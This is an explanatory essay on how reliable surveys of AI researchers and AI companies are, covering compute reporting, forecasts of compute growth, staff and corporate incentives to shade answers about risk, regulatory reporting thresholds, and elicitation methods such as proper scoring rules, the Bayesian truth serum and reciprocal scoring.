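Authors gave a figure higher than the one in their paper three times as often as they gave a lower one. If they had simply misremembered, their answers should have been too high about as often as too low, and a gap this large would almost never happen by chance. Respondents explained that they had run extra experiments that didn't make it into the paper, or had used several clusters and reported only the setup that handled most of the work.

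So the survey answers may be closer to the truth than the published figures, but both are authors' own reports, not usage logs. Some authors may also have exaggerated, or counted GPUs they had access to but didn't use. The comparison shows that "how many GPUs did this paper take?" has at least two honest answers, one for the experiments in the paper and one for the whole project. It can't show how many of the 54 matching answers were right, because authors could have looked up the numbers in their own papers.

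The number of GPUs is also an incomplete measure of use, because eight GPUs running for a day do as much work as one running for eight days. GPU-hours would capture this, but they are the figure papers most often omit. University clusters usually record GPU-hours for every job. If a few universities compared those records with their researchers' survey answers, they could measure the error in those answers directly, at far less cost than an experiment on productivity.

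### Would more compute help?

Researchers' answers about what they would do with more compute are guesses, and comparisons between projects do little to test them. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce papers with more citations. They also found that papers accepted at one conference used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, though the two groups overlapped heavily. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looked at the GPUs reported in NLP papers and reached the conclusion in its title.

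Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that extra GPUs improve research, since rich institutions also have famous professors and more engineers. Because so many papers omit or understate their compute, the true relationship could also be stronger than the measured one.

Gelles and colleagues also worried that if the heaviest users most want more compute, they may take most of what a government programme provides, widening the gap between them and everyone else. According to Allen and Taufer's analysis of usage records, researchers at the top tier of American research universities made up about 71% of users of shared national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The average user at these universities therefore used only about 1.2 times as much as the average user elsewhere, so most of the inequality was in who used the machines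 at all. These records are only a partial test, because they cover every kind of computing research and a researcher at a leading university isn't necessarily a heavy user.

A lottery would be a better test. When a programme has more good applications than it can support, it could choose among them at random and compare what the winners and losers produce over the next few years. It could also ask every applicant beforehand how much the compute would help, to check how accurate researchers' expectations are.

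### What drives the whole field

Questions about the whole field are even harder to answer from direct observation. CSET asked people how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade and would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
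| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Compute fell from first place to fourth, and algorithms rose from last to first.

CSET cautioned that this might reflect "the researchers’ own interests rather than a developing trend", as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin. Researchers may favor better algorithms because inventing them takes the knowledge and creativity they pride themselves on, while buying more chips only takes money. Müller and Bostrom's respondents showed a similar preference a decade earlier. When asked what would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, they ranked some algorithmic approaches highest, followed by computing hardware and then data.

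By contrast, heavy compute users in CSET's survey were more likely than others to agree that compute had driven progress and would continue to. They may have understood better what compute can do, or they may have assumed that the field needed what their own work needed. Either way, the survey's overall percentages depend on how many heavy users replied.

Someone could reasonably expect compute to matter less in future, for example because they believe companies can't keep increasing it so quickly. The question covers the decade ending in 2032, so it is too early to judge the answers. Even then, judging them will be hard because the same companies have been buying more chips while improving their algorithms, which makes the two effects difficult to separate.

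Compute also came first in ESPAI's question about the past. Respondents thought progress would have suffered more if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale than if researcher effort or funding had been halved. The comparison is unequal, even for respondents who understood the question. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold in a decade, falling half as far on a logarithmic scale means falling tenfold. The same budget would then have bought a tenth as much compute as it did, whereas researcher effort would only have been halved.

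Ryan Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, which gives human effort an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45, shows how much the size of a cut matters. Under this formula, halving effort reduces progress by 32% (1 − 0.5^0.55), while cutting compute to a tenth reduces it by 65% (1 − 0.1^0.45). Someone who believed the formula would tell ESPAI that the lack of cheap computing would have reduced progress twice as much as the cut in effort, even though halving compute would have reduced it by 27%, slightly less than halving effort.

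For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing resources. About half expected progress to at least double in speed. The survey had no questions about unlimited data or unlimited colleagues, either of which might have drawn equally high estimates.

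### Ten more years of the same trend

The 2018 survey also includes a compute forecast that we can compare with what happened. Respondents saw an OpenAI chart in which the compute used to train landmark AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. (Other accounts of the same trend, such as CSET's *AI and Compute*, give 3.4 months.) Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how likely the trend was to continue for another five years and for another ten. The combined forecast put the probability that it would continue for ten more years at over 75%.

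A doubling time of *d* months means that compute grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

Allen and Taufer report a more recent doubling time of roughly five months for notable AI models, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5x a year. A doubling time of 3.5 months would mean growth of about 11x a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
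| 3.5 months | 10.8x | 145,000x | 21 billion x |
| 5 months | 5.3x | 4,100x | 17 million x |

At the slower rate, compute would fall short of the 2018 trend by a factor of about 35 after five years and more than 1,000 after ten. The ten years don't end until 2028, but the trend has clearly not continued at its old pace. Because a trend that lasts ten years also lasts five, confidence in the five-year forecast, which ran to 2023, must have been at least as high as in the ten-year one.

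People who gave the old trend a 75% chance of continuing probably hadn't calculated how much it would cost. In a 2023 talk, Micah Musser of CSET extended the trend, assuming that the price of compute halves every two years, and found that by 2026 training one model would cost as much as the whole US economy produces in a year. On the same assumption, the cost of the largest training runs would grow about 7.6-fold every year (10.8 × 0.71). A run that cost $1 million in 2018 would cost about $11 trillion in 2026 and $650 trillion in 2028, several times the yearly output of the whole world.

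Respondents may instead have extended the trend line on the chart they were shown. Everyone saw the same chart, so we can't tell how they would have answered without it. The sample also showed other signs of overconfidence. Of the 157 experts who completed the survey, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one of four near-term events, such as self-driving cars reaching a certain level by a certain year.

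Extending the trend was a mistake when forecasting compute, although that simple rule has often beaten forecasters of AI benchmarks. Benchmark scores can keep rising as long as models improve, but somebody has to pay for compute, so a trend that multiplies the bill by seven or eight every year has to slow down soon. Respondents who knew a great deal about machine learning didn't necessarily know anything about capital spending or chip supply.

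Careful forecasts of compute can also disagree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked participants about hardware costs, spending on training and the efficiency of algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the superforecasters' answers with the figures in the researcher Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when transformative AI will become affordable. The two sets of figures differed substantially on all three topics. Such differences can lead to quite different dates for advanced AI, even if both forecasts assume that it would need the same amount of compute.

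The 2018 respondents' forecasts may be better than they look, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't define when the trend would count as over. A respondent could have taken "this trend" to mean rapid exponential growth at roughly the same pace, and growth of 5x a year is still very fast. On that reading, a forecast of 75% would earn a very good Brier score of 0.06 if the growth lasts until 2028. If the trend means a doubling every 3.5 months, the same forecast scores 0.56, which is worse than guessing.

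## Do companies and their staff have reasons to shade their answers?

A company may have reason to shade its answers about how much compute it uses or how dangerous its newest model is, because those answers can affect its share price, its next release and the laws that apply to it. Its employees share some of these interests and have others of their own.

### Which way the pulls go

Critics accuse AI developers both of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful and of playing it down to keep selling them. One company can have both motives in the same month. While raising money, it benefits from telling investors that its model does the work of a junior engineer. But if reaching a capability threshold would delay the model's release, the company benefits from focusing on how much supervision the model still needs. It may be able to do both without lying, because "does the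 work of" is a loose phrase.

| Pull | Likely effect on answers about danger | Likely effect on answers about ability or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares tied to the company | Lower, if a warning could delay a release | Higher for investors, lower if a threshold depends on the answer |
| Loyalty, or fear of being identified | Closer to the employer's public position | Closer to the employer's public position |
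| A confidentiality agreement | Vague or missing | Vague or missing |
| A wish for stricter regulation | Higher | Higher |
| A wish for lighter regulation | Lower | Lower |
| A wish to seem important | Higher | Higher |
| A wish for more funding or chips | Higher, from people who work on safety | Higher estimates of the compute they need |

Knowing who someone works for isn't enough to correct for bias in their answer. Even a company's position on regulation can be hard to predict, because a large developer may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

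The incentives to shade answers are also much weaker in some surveys than in others. An employee with $2 million in shares who privately thinks the risk of extinction is 20% might consider answering 0% on ESPAI's extinction question to protect her investment. She would gain nothing by lying, because so many of the 1,321 answers in 2023 were exactly 5% that the median would have stayed there whatever she wrote. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, each of the sixteen answers made up 6% of the result, respondents could see which decision the survey was for, and those who gave worrying answers got a follow-up.

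Sincere bias is probably a bigger problem than deliberate lying. Someone who has worked at a company for several years, likes her colleagues and owns shares in it may come to believe that its models are safe. People who work on preventing a catastrophe may also come to believe that one is likely. Promising these people anonymity wouldn't change their answers, because they are already saying what they think.

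### Fear of being identified

Anonymity matters more to people who hold an opinion that their employer wouldn't like. Grace and colleagues told invitees that they would anonymise the results, but each invitation contained a private link. A cautious employee might wonder whether somebody could use the link to identify her answers, and ignoring the email is the easiest way to avoid that risk.

Some employees of AI companies have had concrete reasons to be cautious. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling departing employees' vested shares, though he said OpenAI had never used it. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped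 them from voicing their concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

These critics spoke in public, which is far riskier than answering a survey. Their cases show that some staff were afraid, but not how many others were or whether the fear would change what they told a researcher in confidence.

An experiment could directly measure how much staff shade their answers. An outside organisation would randomly divide a company's staff, promise one half anonymity and ask the other half to sign their answers. It could vary the stated purpose in the same way, telling some people that the survey was for research and others that it would help decide whether to release a model. The main obstacle is sample size. If about half the staff held some opinion, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require around 390 people in each group. Several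 companies would probably have to take part, and they would have to accept that the result might embarrass them.

### What respondents want to happen

People can also use a survey to promote the policies they want. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists participants expressing their preferences instead of their beliefs as a possible problem with earlier surveys. For example, people have a reason to report a high risk if they want governments to slow AI down, or a low one if they don't want governments to intervene.

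Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers were split almost evenly, with 34.7% choosing slower progress, 38.4% faster progress and 26.9% the current speed. If those who wanted slower progress overstated the risks and those who wanted faster progress understated them, the median might hardly move, but the answers would be more spread out than people's real beliefs.

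The split can't show whether anyone did this. A person who believes the risk of extinction is 30% will want slower progress, so the same pattern would appear if everybody told the truth.

Another result counts against the idea that researchers exaggerate the danger to attract money. Grace and colleagues asked about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting advanced AI to do what people want rather than just what they literally ask for. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Respondents who wanted grants for alignment work would have had reason to say that it was. However, most respondents don't work on alignment, so few of them would have received the money.

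The people who run the surveys have interests too. ESPAI and the expert panel both received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on reducing the risks of AI. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits their ability to pick a method because it gave a more striking result, but doesn't limit their choice of questions.

### Industry and academic answers

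If working for a company pushes answers in one direction, people in industry should answer differently from academics, but in ESPAI the two groups barely differed. They gave the same median for extinction. When asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, both also gave medians of 15% for an outcome that is bad on balance and 5% for an extremely bad one. Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, with medians of 30% for one that is good on balance and 12.75% for an extremely good one, compared with 25% and 10% among academics.

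People in industry expected slightly more good from AI, but no less harm. If they were mainly trying to reassure the public, they would have predicted less harm too. Grace and colleagues checked whether several personal characteristics, including employer, were associated with earlier or later forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, and most made little difference.

But few of ESPAI's industry respondents work at the companies that build the largest models, so the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a better test. The institute looked for industry members among people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. It then compared forecasts between every pair of groups among industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

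If the groups held identical views, chance would produce about 20 such differences (5% of 408). The actual count of 32 is somewhat higher, but the same people answered many related questions, so a few unusual panellists could account for the excess. The institute concludes that the results cast doubt on the popular belief that AI companies' employees are more optimistic about rapid progress.

The panel can show whether company staff and academics answer differently, but only if the difference is large. The institute recruited 57 people as industry professionals and 61 as computer scientists. With groups of that size, a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 26 percentage points or more in the share of people holding a view. If 50% of academics and 65% of company staff expected rapid progress, the comparison would usually not detect the difference.

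Industry people were also the hardest to recruit. The panel recruited 57 from a list of 1,640, or 3.5%, compared with 8.5% for computer scientists and 10.9% for policy specialists. ESPAI had the same difficulty. Confidentiality agreements, long working hours and survey payments that are small relative to technology company salaries might each explain part of this. As a result, the surveys have the least information about the people with the strongest reasons to shade their answers.

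Most of these comparisons concern progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the panel, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Comparing those answers by employer would be a better test of whether company staff play down danger than anything in ESPAI, though it would again detect only a large difference.

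### Why a difference wouldn't prove bias

Suppose a much larger survey found that staff at the leading companies expected human-level AI by 2032 and professors expected it by 2045. Staff might give earlier dates because they own shares, which are worth more if their company is about to build human-level AI. But people who expect it soon also have more reason to join these companies, and staff may have used models that professors won't see for months.

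All three explanations predict the same gap, so finding it wouldn't help distinguish them, but seeing how the gap later changes might. If staff were better informed, the gap should shrink when the company releases its model and everyone can try it. If their shares were influencing them, their answers should drift towards outsiders' after they leave and sell. If they joined because of what they already believed, neither event should make much difference.

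Testing this requires asking the same people repeatedly, which the expert panel does. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact that they had also answered the previous summer. Very few panellists will change employers in any one year, but over several years enough could do so for us to learn something.

Finding no difference between company staff and academics doesn't prove that nobody is biased, either. Biases in opposite directions within a company could cancel out. Academics also have interests, such as grants, consulting work and the importance of their field, that could bias their answers in the same direction as those of company staff.

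The panel's forecasts differ most clearly from those of company leaders. When the panel's first results appeared in late 2025, leaders of the main laboratories were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, the panellists gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to some of those predictions, and 28% to a scenario in which progress nearly stalls. In 2026, the median expert predicted that 2050 would be the year when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

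Executives have a stronger motive than the panellists to give early dates, because they are asking investors for tens of billions of dollars. But part of the gap between their dates and the panel's comes from the panel's strict definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, so the executives may still turn out to be closer to the truth.

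Outsiders' answers aren't independent of what companies say. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Among the experts who thought this likely, the most common reason was a claim by the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in January 2025, that his company was "close to solving" one of them. Several who thought it unlikely dismissed the same claim as corporate talk. Even a sincere claim can be too optimistic, and the error then spreads to professors and economists who own no shares in the company, so comparing industry with academia won't reveal it.

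### When the company itself answers

When a company fills in a questionnaire as an organisation, lawyers and press officers may go over each answer, and the respondent can't be anonymous.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sends AI developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index. Outside experts use the answers, along with public documents, to grade each company. The published answers have columns for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although not every company answered every question. In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Companies know the institute would like them to slow down, so they have a reason to be guarded in their answers.

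Three of the questions are about internal deployment, when a company lets its own staff use a new model widely before the public can. One of them covers the safety testing a company requires before internal deployment, with options ranging from no formal requirements to the same requirements as for a public release. OpenAI chose none of them. It wrote that models that had reached or were forecast to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework would need additional safeguards during development, and that it had no such model at the time.

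That may well describe OpenAI's policy accurately, but it leaves out what the company required for powerful models below the Critical level, and all its models were below that level when it answered. The next question was whether the company uses particular safeguards, such as keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer, which doesn't mention records. Another company replied that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product and the type of harm, but it named no safeguards.

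Other answers were much less flattering to the companies. One company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Another said that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after its staff were already using the model widely. These answers are more believable than boasts, because a company that wanted to mislead would be unlikely to give them. They also show that a questionnaire with specific options can get companies to admit things they probably wouldn't volunteer in a press release.

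A blank answer is harder to interpret. It could mean that the company has no safeguards, that its lawyers objected to the question or that nobody had time to answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores only what companies disclose, so its scorers don't have to guess why information is missing. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, and a company that withholds the information doesn't get the point, however good its reasons.

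In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned points on three of the first eighteen indicators, which cover training data. For eleven of the other fifteen, the stated reason was that the information, or further detail about it, was proprietary. On the sources of its licensed data, Anthropic added that disclosure "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is a fair point, because the index measures openness rather than safety, and a careless company could score well by describing its practices in detail.

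The rules make some allowance for a company that can't answer. A developer can get the point on payments for licensed data by saying its contracts forbid disclosure, and the point on the treatment of data workers by saying it doesn't know. This gives companies a reason to explain why they haven't answered, and makes an unexplained refusal more informative.

Companies as a group have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall comes from tougher indicators and from newly added companies with low scores. IBM still scored 95, so it was possible to answer the questions, but IBM wasn't competing to build the most powerful model and had less to lose by answering them.

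### When the law requires an answer

It is harder for a company to ignore a government than to ignore Stanford. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in which companies would report every quarter on such training runs, including any planned for the next six months, and on large computing clusters. They would also have had to describe their security measures and the results of safety tests.

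President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finalized its proposal. The law treats such answers as confidential, so the pilot survey also gave the public nothing to compare with the companies' own statements.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act gave the Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying incorrect or misleading information.

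A penalty that large should outweigh most of the benefit of underreporting, provided that somebody could detect the underreporting. The threshold also creates a new motive to underreport, because developers take on extra duties once a model exceeds 10^25 operations. Figures slightly under that line therefore deserve more suspicion than others.

### Checking a compute figure

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how to estimate training compute. Developers can use any method that they judge to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. One approach starts from the hardware:

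compute = number of chips × running time × top speed per chip × share of top speed achieved

The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which is where the six comes from.

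The two formulas use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other. Meta disclosed enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in July 2024, for anyone to do this. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta reported. Meta also stated that training took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and that the chips ran at roughly 40% of that speed. With these figures, the hardware formula gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

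The results differ by about 16%, possibly because some of the chip-hours went on restarts or later stages of training. To fake the total convincingly, Meta would have had to falsify several numbers so that they agreed with each other, and some of those numbers would also appear in electricity bills and purchase orders. Anyone can check the parameter count by downloading the model.

Most leading developers don't release their models or publish these numbers. Stanford's index asked for the size of the training data to only one significant figure, such as "3 trillion tokens", and Anthropic declined to give it. Outsiders need both that number and the number of parameters to use the second formula.

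Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware used. Suppose they believe that a company trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip running at 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations per second. That comes to 3.1 × 10^25 operations. But they might be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two, and about the training time and the share of top speed by a factor of 1.5 each. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2.5, so the true figure is probably between 1.3 and 7.7 × 10^25.

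This is precise enough to show that the model is above the EU's threshold and below the one in Biden's order. It could expose a company that claimed to have used a tenth of the real amount, but not one that understated its compute by a third. Satellite images and power connections can narrow the range by showing how many chips a site could run at once, though not which model the chips were training. Only the company's own logs can settle disputes over smaller differences.

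Even with complete logs, people can disagree about what to count. Under the EU's 30% margin, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 0.93 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and still be within the permitted error. Logs also can't be used to check a company's forecast of what it will need, and a developer asking a government for chips, land or electricity has a reason to forecast high.

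### Checking a judgement about risk

No records exist that would let an auditor verify a company's opinion that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the company puts the chance at 0.1% and the auditor thinks it is 2%, they can still disagree after reading all the company's documents.

Sincere bias limits what a government can enforce. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that hid a failed test could therefore be breaking the law, but one that interpreted a test result unusually optimistically probably would not be, even if share ownership had influenced its interpretation.

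The law is more effective where someone can verify compliance. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a stage the Future of Life Institute also asked about. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it ran them before its staff began using the model, and whether its summary omits results that its own researchers found alarming, even though she can't determine whether its risk estimate is right.

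## Which elicitation methods make answers more accurate or more truthful?

An inspector can't verify a company's opinion about risk, but survey designers can give respondents reasons to think harder and to say what they really believe. These aims are separate, since a method might get an employee to admit she thinks a model is dangerous without making her any better at judging whether it is.

### Paying for accuracy

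The simplest incentive is to wait for the outcome and pay people according to a proper scoring rule. Suppose a researcher believes that an event has a 5% chance of happening, and her pay falls as her Brier score rises (the score is the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome). If she says 5%, the score she expects is

0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475

If she says 20% to make people take the danger seriously, she expects

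0.05 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.070

Exaggerating costs her 0.0225, which is the square of the gap between 5% and 20%. The same is true for any belief *p* and any stated probability *q*:

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only if she tells the truth.

This penalty almost disappears for rare disasters. Someone who believes the chance is 0.01% but reports 1% has exaggerated a hundredfold, yet her expected Brier score worsens by only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. If the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, her expected loss is about a penny, compared with $2.25 for someone who believes 5% and reports 20%. Most people would therefore have little financial reason to spend an afternoon researching the rarer event.

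A logarithmic rule, which scores people on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, does better. It penalizes the hundredfold exaggeration about a tenth as much as an exaggeration from 5% to 20%, compared with less than a two-hundredth as much under the Brier score. But the penalty is infinite for anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, and many survey respondents say 0%.

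Neither rule works for extinction. Nobody can collect a payment if extinction happens, so a forecaster's pay can depend only on her score if it doesn't, which is *q*². That score is lowest if she says 0%, whatever she believes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses this objection to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most of the tournament's prize money was for other things, such as making persuasive arguments, forecasting smaller events that might lead to extinction, and guessing what other participants would say.

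Paying only the best forecaster can encourage people to report more confidence than they have, even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty when everyone is paid by their own score. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the best score wins $100. If they all say 60%, they split the prize and get $10 each. If one of them says 100% instead, she wins the whole $100 whenever the event happens, so her expected winnings are $60.

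Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether rewarding accuracy improves forecasts. They asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told 423 people that the five with the best Brier scores would each win $100, and told another 433 that the five winners would be drawn at random. The median person in the first group was more accurate by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and spent 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the second group. Seventeen superforecasters were more accurate than the first group by about a third of a standard deviation, but their median time was over two hours.

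Paying people for accuracy helped a little, and choosing people who were already good at forecasting seems to have helped more. Payment also can't give people information they lack. METR offered to pay experts for accurate forecasts of its 2025 productivity trial, but the experts still got the direction of the effect wrong. ESPAI pays its respondents only for taking part, so its payments don't reward accuracy.

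### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Staff surveys often ask for opinions that nobody can compare with a later outcome. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to pay for honest answers to such questions, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. They then earn a score for their own answer:

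score = log(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions about the others.

The method gives a positive score to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An employee who privately considers a model dangerous will usually expect more of her colleagues to share that opinion than an unworried employee would. She therefore thinks the group will underestimate how common her opinion is, so she expects to receive a positive score if she reports it honestly.

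In a simple example, everyone at a company knows that either 60% or 20% of the staff privately think a model is dangerous, and considers the two equally likely before considering their own opinion. A worried employee puts the chance of the 60% case at three in four and predicts that 50% of the staff will answer "dangerous". An unworried employee puts that chance at one in three and predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

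| | 60% think it dangerous | 20% think it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for "dangerous" | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Score for answering "dangerous" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for answering "safe" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

Both employees do best by telling the truth. The worried employee expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, if she answers "dangerous", and −0.19 if she answers "safe". The unworried employee expects 0.05 if he answers "safe" and −0.28 if he answers "dangerous".

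The proof depends on some strong assumptions. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about the group and differ only in their own opinions. The group must be large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the share giving each answer, and a staff of sixteen is too small for that. Each person must also expect the others to be honest. An employee who thinks all her colleagues will say "safe" to please the company can no longer assume that an honest answer will earn her the most.

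Experiments suggest that the method can still work on ordinary people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which people said whether they recognised brand names, scientific terms and other items. The researchers had invented a third of the items, so they knew which claims were false. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and people whose pay depended on their score made fewer such claims. But little is at stake in claiming to know a brand, and a few dollars would not be enough to get an employee who fears for her job to speak up.

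The truth serum also rewards people for honestly reporting mistaken beliefs, such as an exaggerated view of their model's safety shared by everyone at their company.

A related method also tries to identify the correct answer. If 60% of people choose answer A over answer B, but respondents predicted on average that 75% would, then B is "surprisingly popular", with 40% against a predicted 25%, and the method selects B. The reasoning is that people who know something most others don't will also expect most others to get the question wrong. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* says the method has a big advantage over prediction markets because the organisers never need to learn the truth, so they could apply it to almost any topic. For AI risk, this is also a weakness. The method works if a minority has better information, and no trivia question can show whether the minority who worry about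 extinction have better information or just a different temperament.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is the method that forecasters have used on AI risk. The organiser divides good forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. She expects the other group to study the question carefully, so her best guess about their answer should be her best guess about the truth.

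Karger and colleagues admit that the forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all work hard and say 500 million, or all say zero without doing the work. Either way, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. But if the others know that at least one person will always do the work, they can no longer expect to win by saying zero.

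Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article will ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Large groups whose members share what they find partly solve this. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

The mathematical argument for the method assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth, so that forecasters don't share the same error. If they do, both groups will agree on an answer that includes the error, and they will score well. A forecaster who notices the error has an incentive not to correct her answer, because the correction would move it away from the other group's median.

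In the experiment on COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a third group of 428 people competed for prizes based on reciprocal scoring. Their median accuracy was almost identical to that of the group competing on Brier scores, and clearly better than that of the group with no incentive to be accurate. They did slightly worse than the Brier group on a second measure, which also used the ranges people gave.

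This is encouraging, but the participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, who were themselves competing to be right about outcomes that anyone could check a few weeks later. The study didn't test two groups guessing about each other. No group's answers about extinction by 2100 can be checked that soon.

A second study in August 2020 did use two groups, each a team of a dozen people with strong forecasting records. Karger and colleagues asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would be perfect agreement). But both expected too few deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, compared with just under 379,000 reported in the United States. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died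 by the end of September.

The two teams' close agreement showed that the method gives repeatable answers, but the death toll showed that those answers were far from the truth. The ranking of policies may still have been useful, since a forecaster can be wrong about total deaths and right about which policy saves more lives. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. It gave weak support to a three-week stay-at-home order, which the teams had ranked first among single measures, though the version they considered was stricter than most real ones.

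The method also didn't make everyone truthful. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements. The 2022 tournament did this for every question about a date after 2030, asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group who were best at these predictions with the whole group.

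| Median forecast for 2100 | All experts | Best-scoring experts | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

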